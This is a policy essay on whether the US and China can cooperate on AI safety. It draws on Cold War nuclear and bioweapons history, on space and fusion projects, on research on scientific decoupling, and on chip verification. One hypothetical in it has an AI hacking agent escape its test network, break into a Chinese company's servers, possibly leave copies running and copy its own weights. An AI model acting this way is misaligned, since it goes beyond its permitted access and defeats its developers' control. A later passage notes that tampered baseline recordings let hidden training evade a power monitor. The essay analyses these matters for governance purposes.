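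In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Americans suspected the truth but could not prove it. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role in the outbreak.

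Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation was real. If so, the lack of inspections both made Soviet cheating easy and left the Soviets with no way to learn that the Americans had stopped.

Inspections might not have caught the Soviet programme. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and a laboratory can clean them before visitors arrive. American and British experts who toured Biopreparat sites in 1991 saw things that alarmed them, but their hosts had an innocent explanation for each. Most members of the convention later negotiated a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American defence research and company secrets without catching cheats. The Baruch Plan had failed over the same trade-off between transparency and security.

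The convention turned the American decision to give up biological weapons into a legal duty for later presidents, and no government today openly claims a right to have them. But signing it proved to be very weak evidence of restraint. Biological weapons also resemble AI more than missiles do in one respect, because a forbidden project can look almost the same as a lawful commercial one.

### American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

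Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China began as ordinary science. In July 1978, half a year before the two countries established full diplomatic relations, Los Alamos received a Chinese delegation interested in nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia, had quiet links to the Chinese weapons programme and spent the next sixteen years bringing the two sides together. Hecker, who wrote a history of these exchanges, took part in them and has a reputation to defend, because the later accusations of spying concerned the laboratory he had directed. But his account is unusually detailed about what each side gained.

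The Americans learned a great deal. Agnew walked through the tunnels at China's test site, Lop Nur, and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who visited in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. By May 1994, talks with Chinese weapons scientists had led Hecker and his colleagues to conclude that Chinese warheads probably lacked safety features standard in American ones, so that, for instance, an accidental explosion at a single point might produce a nuclear yield. That October Hecker toured the weapons laboratories at Mianyang with four colleagues, not knowing that China was carrying out a nuclear test the same week.

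In July 1994 the State Department approved a programme of exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science, where trust is easiest to build, and move on to warhead safety. Officials who worried about espionage, and about China's links to Pakistan and North Korea, restricted the programme to less sensitive subjects such as accounting for nuclear material. The high point was a week in June 1998, when the two sides showed Chinese officials in Beijing how to protect nuclear material with an integrated set of sensors, locks and records.

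The programme ended the following year. A House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads, and newspapers presented Los Alamos as the source. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations about the laboratory. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah did find that China had obtained secret warhead information through espionage, including about the W88, which American submarines carry. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones, and it urged the government not to end scientific contacts. Congress and the administration ignored that advice, and China broke off all contact with the American laboratories for several years.

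Attempts to restart the exchanges failed over the word "beneficial". China's weapons chiefs wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get Bush administration officials to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". A Chinese colleague told Hecker that the word mattered because the Chinese public had also believed the Cox Report, and the country's bomb designers had lost face even with their families.

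Cooperation survived by moving to civilian institutions. The two countries secured radioactive material at sites near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker moved to Stanford University and took part in workshops with Chinese experts on nuclear terrorism. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes these workshops. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* counts the civilian work as a success, though a more limited one than the American programme with Russia. Hecker believes the work made material safer at all Chinese nuclear sites but says he cannot tell how much of it the military sites adopted.

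Official contact on nuclear security has since broken down too. Strategic competition has "derailed" it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. The remaining contact is a dialogue between experts, which NTI organises with two Chinese bodies. The experts met at the jointly built centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. According to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, they agreed that people must stay involved in every decision AI helps to make inside a nuclear plant, and that no country should attack nuclear plants in wartime.

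This is a real but small remnant of cooperation. The experts cannot commit their governments, and NTI has an interest in describing its meetings as productive. Hecker cites Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who found in a 2020 assessment that similar unofficial talks helped each side understand the other but had no lasting effect on policy and did little to reduce mistrust.

The exchanges may have helped China to build better weapons. Hecker answers the charge of grand theft by arguing that China was less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories worked, trained people and tied experiments to computer models. A critic could reply that this is worse, since research methods remain useful after a stolen design has gone out of date. Tacit knowledge makes safety cooperation valuable, but a rival can also use it for other purposes.

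China built modern weapons laboratories despite the American withdrawal, and its weapons scientists continued to work with Russia's. The United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme and the chance to discuss warhead safety. Those losses have to be weighed against whatever secrets the withdrawal protected, which nobody outside the two governments can measure.

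### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works and found that writers use nuclear history in three main ways. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite plans like Acheson-Lilienthal to show that governments can take bold ideas seriously. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, and that a policy's failure to transfer is itself a lesson. This argument is reasonable for generating ideas but is a poor defence of predictions, because if both a match and a mismatch count as lessons, nothing could show that the analogy was misleading.

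Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. This may be the most important difference between the two technologies for predicting whether rivals will cooperate. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the superpowers supported the treaty once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else. Bessent's proposal to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists follows the same logic, so it has a better precedent than any plan for the United States and China to limit themselves.

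Verification is the other major difference. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will be harmful. They also describe AI as advancing in small laboratories and computing clusters, but this is much less true at the frontier, where training takes tens of thousands of chips. Baker, also covered in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons by focusing on chips. But chips give off no radiation, and there is no nuclear equivalent of publishing a model's weights for anyone to copy.

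Private companies lead AI development, which moves faster than most treaties can be negotiated. No AI disaster has shown the danger as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did little damage, so leaders can still disagree about whether the danger is real. Some differences favour cooperation, though. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their relations are less zero-sum.

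People who want rivals to cooperate on AI tend to cite the test-site visits of 1988 or the help for Russia in the 1990s. Both came when the rivalry was easing or over, so they may show only that better relations produce cooperation. The locks of the early 1960s and New START's survival after Crimea are better evidence that cooperation can survive bad relations, because relations were poor at the time.

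In 1978 most lists of successes would have wrongly included the Biological Weapons Convention. Sceptics also choose their examples selectively. They often cite the failure of the Baruch Plan, which asked for nearly the hardest thing possible. Ding's comparison of four cases is more useful than most because it includes two refusals, but in all four the United States was the country deciding whether to help. A fairer sample would start with every occasion when one rival asked another for help or restraint, including unsuccessful requests such as the one Agnew carried home from Lop Nur.

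## Cooperation between rivals in civil science and technology

Rivals have also worked together on vaccines, satellites, space stations and fusion power. These projects exposed fewer military secrets than work on warheads, which should have made them easier for governments to keep separate from politics. Some continued through wars, but others ended once relations worsened.

### Projects that lasted and projects that ended

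| Project | Who gained | What stayed secret | Who could leave | What happened in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1959–1980 | Every country | Nothing in the campaign itself | Anyone, at the risk of new outbreaks | It continued through the Vietnam War |
| INTELSAT satellites, from 1964 | Members, above all the United States | Rocket technology | Anyone able to build a rival network | Moscow founded its own network but still used an INTELSAT link |
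| Apollo–Soyuz, 1972–1975 | Both sides, mostly in prestige | Most of each spacecraft's design | Either side, at little cost | No second flight took place |
| International Space Station, from 1998 | All partners | Technology inside each partner's modules | Anyone, but the station might be lost | It continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| ITER fusion reactor, agreed in 2006 | All seven members, if it works | Very little | Any member except the EU, after ten years | Russia kept delivering parts after 2022 |
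| NASA and China, since 2011 | Neither side, apart from small exchanges | Almost everything | Congress has barred most cooperation | China built its own space station |

In the smallpox campaign, the rivals' interests hardly conflicted. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradication to the World Health Organization in 1958, and from 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified effort. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. Neither superpower gained anything from outbreaks in India or Ethiopia, and each could do its share without entering the other's laboratories. Yet during the same years the Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon. According to the defector Ken Alibek, it used a strain that a Soviet medical team had brought home from India. The campaign eradicated smallpox without making the rivals more honest with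 each other. Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating.

INTELSAT, a consortium led by the United States, ran the first global network of communications satellites. American and British engineers taught other countries to build and run ground stations, but for many years the satellites went up only on American rockets from Florida, because a rocket that can launch a satellite is much like a long-range missile. This arrangement let the United States share a useful technology while keeping its most dangerous part. It also annoyed allies, and when Washington would launch a Franco-German satellite only if it did not compete commercially, Europe had a strong reason to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

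The American and Russian space programmes worked together on both Apollo–Soyuz and the International Space Station, but the two projects gave them very different reasons to continue. For Apollo–Soyuz, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. Engineers had to agree on a docking mechanism, but neither side needed the other once the flight was over. President Reagan let the agreement behind the project lapse in 1982 in protest at martial law in Poland.

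On the International Space Station, Russian engines keep the orbit from decaying, and the United States supplies much of the electricity. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of Russia's space agency threatened to pull out, but that autumn an American and a Russian each flew on the other country's rocket. Russia later agreed to stay until 2028. The European Space Agency, another partner in the station, broke off a joint Mars rover mission with Russia in 2022. The partners and the crisis were the same in both cases, so Europe probably left the Mars mission but not the station because leaving the mission endangered nothing already in orbit.

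ITER, an experimental reactor in France, has kept the United States, China and Russia in one project by having each member build parts and share the results. But Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies are on track to overtake it. These problems may partly explain why the cooperation has lasted, since no member expects the reactor to give a rival an advantage soon.

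The American ban on working with China in space shows what happens without such ties. Since 2011, a clause in US spending laws, named after Congressman Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance. China still finished its own space station in 2022 and brought back rock from the far side of the Moon in 2024. Supporters of the ban can reply that China would have done this anyway, and perhaps sooner with American help. Even under the ban, the two countries' space agencies exchanged data on their Mars orbiters in 2021 to avoid a collision. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the ban ended most collaboration but left room for some coordination.

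### The 1979 science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), Washington wanted closer ties with China partly to counter the Soviet Union. That reason disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but by then scientists had their own reasons to continue. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits the agreement with advances in health and environmental technology, and with encouraging universities and laboratories to work together outside government channels.

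The United States and China normally renewed their science and technology cooperation agreement every five years. In August 2023 and again in February 2024, they extended it by only six months, as Han and Razdan reported. On 13 December 2024 they signed a new five-year deal, which they had narrowed to basic research, according to McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The State Department promised that the deal "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies", a category that includes AI. Some Republicans still objected that the decision should have waited for President Trump, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

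Chinese state media took the renewal as a good sign. CGTN (2026) described cooperation as evolving into a "more selective and layered framework" focused on non-sensitive research. That is accurate, but it means the two countries kept the agreement by excluding the technologies over which they compete most.

China's priorities may have changed too. Its five-year plan for 2016–2020 included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since then did not. The Quincy Institute warns against taking this to mean that China no longer cares about such cooperation.

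### What the China Initiative did to science

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, and ended it in early 2022. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese affiliations or income, and only a small share included espionage charges. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, had begun its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China.

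Three studies have measured how US–China tensions affected scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers the publication records of American life scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines grants and research topics across American science and engineering. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China. All three used difference-in-differences. They compared how much the output or funding of exposed scientists changed after 2018 with the change among similar scientists who were less exposed, and attributed the difference to the tensions.

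| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 American scientists who had written with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had written only with colleagues in other foreign countries | Papers −2.1%, citations −10.1% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 American scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | US federal funding −17.5%, all funding −10.8% |
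| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers who often wrote with Americans and never with Europeans | Chinese researchers who often wrote with Europeans and never with Americans | Citations −6%, papers in top journals about −9% |

The agreement between the studies is reassuring, but the exact figures are less certain than they look. In the study by Jia and colleagues, scientists with Chinese co-authors started with more than three times as many citations as the comparison group. Adjusting for earlier output and ethnicity roughly halved the estimated fall in citations, and unmeasured differences could change the estimate again. Aghion and colleagues mention research showing that Chinese authors began to cite Americans less, so some American papers may have lost Chinese citations without being any worse. They also acknowledge that a study much like theirs found a considerably smaller effect.

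The most obvious rival explanation, the pandemic, cannot account for the start of the decline, which Jia and colleagues date to 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union* (2022) found the same timing, and a sharper fall in China's joint papers with the United States than with the EU. The pandemic may have deepened the decline, since it made travel to China difficult for years.

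Much of the damage came from researchers' fear of working with China. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities, in which 16 per cent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was a wish to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative. Jia and colleagues interviewed twelve scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start new projects with China. Such projects would have taken years to produce papers, so publication data that end in 2021 probably miss part of the loss.

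Some scientists changed research topics. The MIT engineer Gang Chen, whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case a year later, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that scientists who changed topics generally lost less funding, but that switching did not help in the most sensitive fields, including electronics and digital hardware, and gave Asian and early-career scientists little protection. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the exposed group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

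A supporter of the initiative could point out that China lost more. In 2018, 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, while 99,000 Americans were working with Chinese colleagues. Aghion and colleagues roughly extrapolate that China, which published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, would otherwise have published 72,000, though they stress that its output kept growing strongly. Anyone who wants the largest possible American lead might still call the initiative a success. But both countries would have published the lost papers openly, and none of the studies measured how many secrets the restrictions protected.

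### Joint research on AI

American and Chinese researchers still write many AI papers together. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), using data from Georgetown University, counted more than 46,000 in a decade, more than for any other pair of countries. But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

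ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from an Australian think tank that has long warned about Chinese research links, found the same peak across 74 critical technologies. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved Americans, but the share has since fallen to just over a quarter. ASPI also measured "collaboration intensity", which allows for the growth of science in both countries:

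$$I(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

Adjusted for the two countries' total output, and weighted by how many of a paper's authors come from each, joint research between the United States and China is drifting back to its 2005 level. The adjustment matters because joint papers can increase while becoming a smaller part of each country's research. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), counted 2.1 per cent more joint AI papers in 2021 than in 2020, after a fourfold rise since 2010.

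*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that between 2000 and 2021 Japan, Canada, Australia, France and several other countries built stronger ties with both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China.

AI safety research followed the wider pattern at first. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year for which they have complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, so even the partnership with China was a small part of the field.

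More recent figures count papers by country but don't measure collaboration. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, citing the 2026 AI Index, reports that China published 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, against 394 from the United States. China was behind the year before, and such a large swing may be partly due to how the index selects papers. If the figures are even roughly right, American safety researchers who avoid Chinese colleagues are cutting themselves off from more of their field than they were in 2017.

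Fewer AI specialists are also moving to the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the fall at 89 per cent since 2017, and at 80 per cent in the last year. These figures cover arrivals from every country, so rivalry with China can explain only part of the fall.

### A four-day ban at a leading conference

In March 2026 the dispute reached the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important in AI. Chinese researchers had presented more papers there than Americans the year before, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

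On 23 March the foundation that runs NeurIPS stated in a handbook that it could not provide "services", including peer review, to people representing sanctioned institutions. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time the foundation had explicitly tied submissions to American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that also covered many organisations the law did not require the conference to exclude, including Huawei and SenseTime.

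China's largest federation of scientists, the China Association for Science and Technology, announced a boycott of the AI conference NeurIPS after a ban on papers (The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*). The NeurIPS foundation reversed the policy after four days. It apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). According to The Wire China, the foundation had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

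Even after the correction, the Chinese association still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The federation also began asking the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make them more competitive. Contact has continued, however, and the organising committee for the meeting that opens in Sydney on 6 December includes researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

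Organisations had overreacted in this way before. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on the Kepler telescope, then relented after other astronomers protested and Wolf said that his law did not require it. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE briefly stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. Lawyers have good reason to be cautious when a mistake could bring a penalty and excluding too many people does their client little harm. Scientific cooperation can therefore shrink much more than a government has ordered.

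### Where frontier AI fits

The space station is the best evidence that cooperation lasts when neither side can leave without losing something it needs. But Washington and Moscow built that dependence in the 1990s, when they were on good terms, and governments seldom choose to depend on a current rival. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* cites GPS as a product of global collaboration, but the American military built it, and Russia and China each have their own satellite navigation systems. The closest equivalent in AI is China's need for American-designed chips, but Washington is restricting the supply and Beijing wants China to stop relying on them.

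Smallpox eradication and ITER did not require that kind of dependence, because no country expected a rival's share of the benefits to threaten it. Frontier AI is different because the same model can serve a hospital and an army, and its value is immediate. Scott also notes that the space race had clear milestones, such as the Moon landing, whereas AI development has no definite endpoint. The United States had already won the race to the Moon when it agreed to Apollo–Soyuz. If AI development has no endpoint, the leader may never feel secure enough to relax.

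Joint AI research is also easy to abandon. Collaboration between American and Chinese scientists could end without a government order, because thousands of researchers could each decide that the next project was not worth the risk. In the smallpox campaign, an international organisation acted as an intermediary between the two sides and gave doctors an official reason to work together. American AI researchers have had much less official justification for working with Chinese colleagues since the science agreement stopped covering their field.

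Frontier AI as a whole therefore looks more like the projects that ended, but some parts of its governance resemble the exchange of data about spacecraft around Mars, where each side needed to know only enough to avoid a collision. If both countries came to rely on a shared service, such as one that warned of dangerous AI incidents, it might eventually be as hard to leave as the space station. But Europe's response to American control of satellite launches suggests that each country would start building its own version if the other could switch the service off.

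## Which AI safety work rivals can share

Whether governments can keep AI safety cooperation separate from the contest for advantage depends on what they share. The orbital data that the American and Chinese space agencies exchanged in 2021 could not have helped either of them build a better spacecraft. Sharing AI safety research, however, could help a rival build a better model, because one finding may make a model both safer and more useful.

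### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues list four things that can go wrong when rivals work together on technical AI safety:

1. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some safety methods also improve a model's performance.
2. It may help the rival more than the country that shares.
3. It may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate what AI hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, researchers need detailed knowledge of those networks.
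4. It may give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They then rated four areas of research on each risk. The tasks in the table are examples from their paper, but each rating applies to a whole area.

| Area | Example of a joint task | Dangerous capabilities everywhere | Rival gains more | Sensitive information | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
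| Protocols | Agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report must contain | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Develop a way to check how developers use their chips | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Stop models from scoring well because they trained on the test questions | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
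| Infrastructure | Build a shared computing cluster for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Companies in both countries have signed safety commitments, including 17 Chinese firms in 2024, and officials could compare these without learning any secrets. A shared protocol is useful for getting both countries to act at the same point, for example by defining when a developer must stop and report. It won't teach anyone how to make a model safer if it contains only common knowledge. The main danger is that states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own industries.

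Verification mechanisms suit cooperation between rivals because the checker confirms a claim instead of exploring a system. A checker given a model and a dataset might confirm that the developer trained the model on that data, whereas an open-ended audit would try to find out what data the developer used. Rivals can also agree in advance how much the checker will see. Members of the Open Skies Treaty let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector inside a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner who helps build the checking tool could hide a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

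A shared computing cluster is riskier, because computers meant for safety research can also train harmful systems. Each partner would, however, have a better chance of noticing such misuse. Software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, is much less sensitive.

The ranking is more useful than the ratings. Bucknall and colleagues do not define "minimal" or "moderate", and they rate nothing above moderate. They leave the benefits of each area for later research. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and so has an interest in finding that cooperation is feasible.

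### Tests for weapons-related abilities

Both governments want to know whether a model could help someone make a virus, so evaluations seem natural to share, but anyone who obtains a good test also gets some of the knowledge it is meant to keep out of the wrong hands. The test has to cover the steps where amateurs fail, and graders need the right answers to mark it.

Testers also need to know the most a model can do, so they develop ways to draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some commercial models. A rival could use a similar trick to improve its own models' performance. Test scores would also help a developer who wanted to build a dangerous system, because they would show whether each change had worked.

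Rivals could fairly safely share tests for biased or false answers. For tests that concern weapons, they could share the procedure and keep the questions secret. They might agree on how many attempts a model gets, whether testers first remove its safeguards, and how to report the results, while each government writes its own questions. The World Internet Conference study recommends starting with exchanges about methods and gradually moving towards recognising each other's results. With the questions secret, however, neither side could tell whether the other's were too easy. Secure computing environments that keep the test data private may eventually solve this, but they are still at an early stage.

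The same study also proposes joint evaluations of the risks to critical infrastructure. These are much less realistic between Washington and Beijing, because each would have to show the other where its systems are weak.

### The case against technical cooperation

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends that American officials talk to China about risk management and incident reporting, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical work. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method works equally well for teaching a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. Another is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Discoveries in that field have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful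 to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

Sceptics can go further and argue that any safety exchange helps a rival, because a country may use AI more once it is safer, just as people with better seatbelts and brakes may drive faster. If American advice halved the accident rate of Chinese military AI, but China then used the AI three times as often, accidents would rise by half. This argument also applies to non-technical advice, as RAND partly concedes.

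The seatbelt argument is a sound warning, but it doesn't apply in every case. It assumes that a rival would otherwise hold back, and a government that fears losing a race may deploy an unsafe system anyway. Sharing published research gives away little, so sceptics have a stronger case about unpublished methods that only one side has. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these methods eventually, but points out that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress sped up.

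RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States clearly led China in technical safety. China has since published more papers on responsible AI, which makes that lead less certain, although the number of papers does not measure their quality. RAND also thought the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

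The disagreement with Bucknall and colleagues, two of whom work at RAND, is mostly about verification. A ban on technical cooperation would rule out joint work on verification, but RAND's reasons for a ban hardly apply to it, because a better way of measuring a data centre's electricity use does not make anyone's model more capable. A device for measuring this may also require less trust between engineers than the complex nuclear locks Ding studied, provided it is simple enough for both sides to inspect.

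### An alert about an escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a way onto the internet and enters the servers of a Chinese shipping firm. The company shuts the agent down but cannot tell whether copies of it are still running elsewhere. If Chinese defenders discover the intrusion on their own, they will see an attack from an American network.

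After the Beijing summit of May 2026, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a dedicated line for such incidents. It would carry technical facts but no intelligence or accusations. Civilian agencies with technical staff would run it, because existing lines are slow and vulnerable to politics. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001.

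Elmgren and Koh leave the wording of a notice open. The World Internet Conference study suggests common fields for describing the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. A notice would need to be more specific to be useful in this case.

| What the notice must contain | What it reveals about the sender | What the receiver could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that an American company's agent did this and that nobody ordered it | A failure to contain the agent | Material for propaganda or demands for concessions |
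| When the agent got out and whether it is still active | How quickly the company noticed | Very little |
| The internet addresses it used and the Chinese systems it entered | How well the company tracks its agents | Clues about the company's network |
| The software flaw or stolen password that let it in | Part of the agent's hacking ability | A way into other systems with the same weakness |
| Whether it can copy itself, and how to recognise a copy | Some of the model's most sensitive abilities | A chance to capture the agent and study it |
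| What the company has done, what it asks of the receiver, and whom to call | How the sender handles emergencies | An opening to demand more access |

The notice can leave out the model's weights, how the company trained it and what the test was for. It should also not mention victims in other countries, whose governments need to be warned separately.

The software flaw is the hardest item to decide on. The Americans could send the times and addresses at once and describe the flaw only when a fix was ready, which would give Chinese hackers less chance to exploit it. But if copies of the agent were spreading through that flaw, the delay would leave Chinese networks exposed. It would be even worse if the agent had copied its own weights to a Chinese server. Washington might then prefer to say nothing, because a full warning would lead Chinese investigators to one of America's best models, and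 nobody could verify that they had kept a promise to delete it.

On the scale that Bucknall and colleagues use, agreeing on an incident report form carries minimal risk, but filling it in could carry much more. Incident reporting could therefore reveal more technical secrets than its place among the non-technical options suggests. A government could also send the receiver a false notice to pass off deliberate spying as an accident. Chinese defenders could check the times and addresses in the notice against their own records, but they could not verify the claim that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

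Even so, both sides have good reason to use the channel. The Chinese firm may find the agent anyway, and an early admission is easier to believe than one made after an accusation. Beijing would get no more warnings if it exploited this one.

Many incidents would not reach the channel. Elmgren and Koh limit it to events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 would probably not have qualified. A government also cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. Of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference study, only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for notifying other countries.

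In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings to agree on definitions, share routine information and review incidents afterwards. Officials could then settle some of these questions before either government has to send a real warning through the channel they agreed on in September.

### What inspectors can check today

An agreement to limit AI training needs ways to find the chips and check how they are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can still find most data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The cooling plants at such sites look unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

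Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. The time $t$ that a hidden site needs for a training run is

$$t=\frac{C}{N\,f\,u}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in the run, $N$ the number of chips, $f$ the operations each chip can perform per second, and $u$ the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would need about eight years for $10^{27}$ operations, 290 days for $10^{26}$ and only three days for $10^{24}$. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. Satellites would therefore be a serious obstacle to breaking the loosest limit but almost none to breaking the strictest. As developers learn to do more with less computing, the looser limits will also protect less.

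These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

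Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure the chips' electrical current from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current differed from the recorded pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

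The result is promising because the sensor does not need access to the model or the chip's design. But Kimpson used one chip and a very small model. At the same error rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the signals or investigate only a sample. An operator who tampers with the original recordings can also make the monitor miss hidden training without raising an alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

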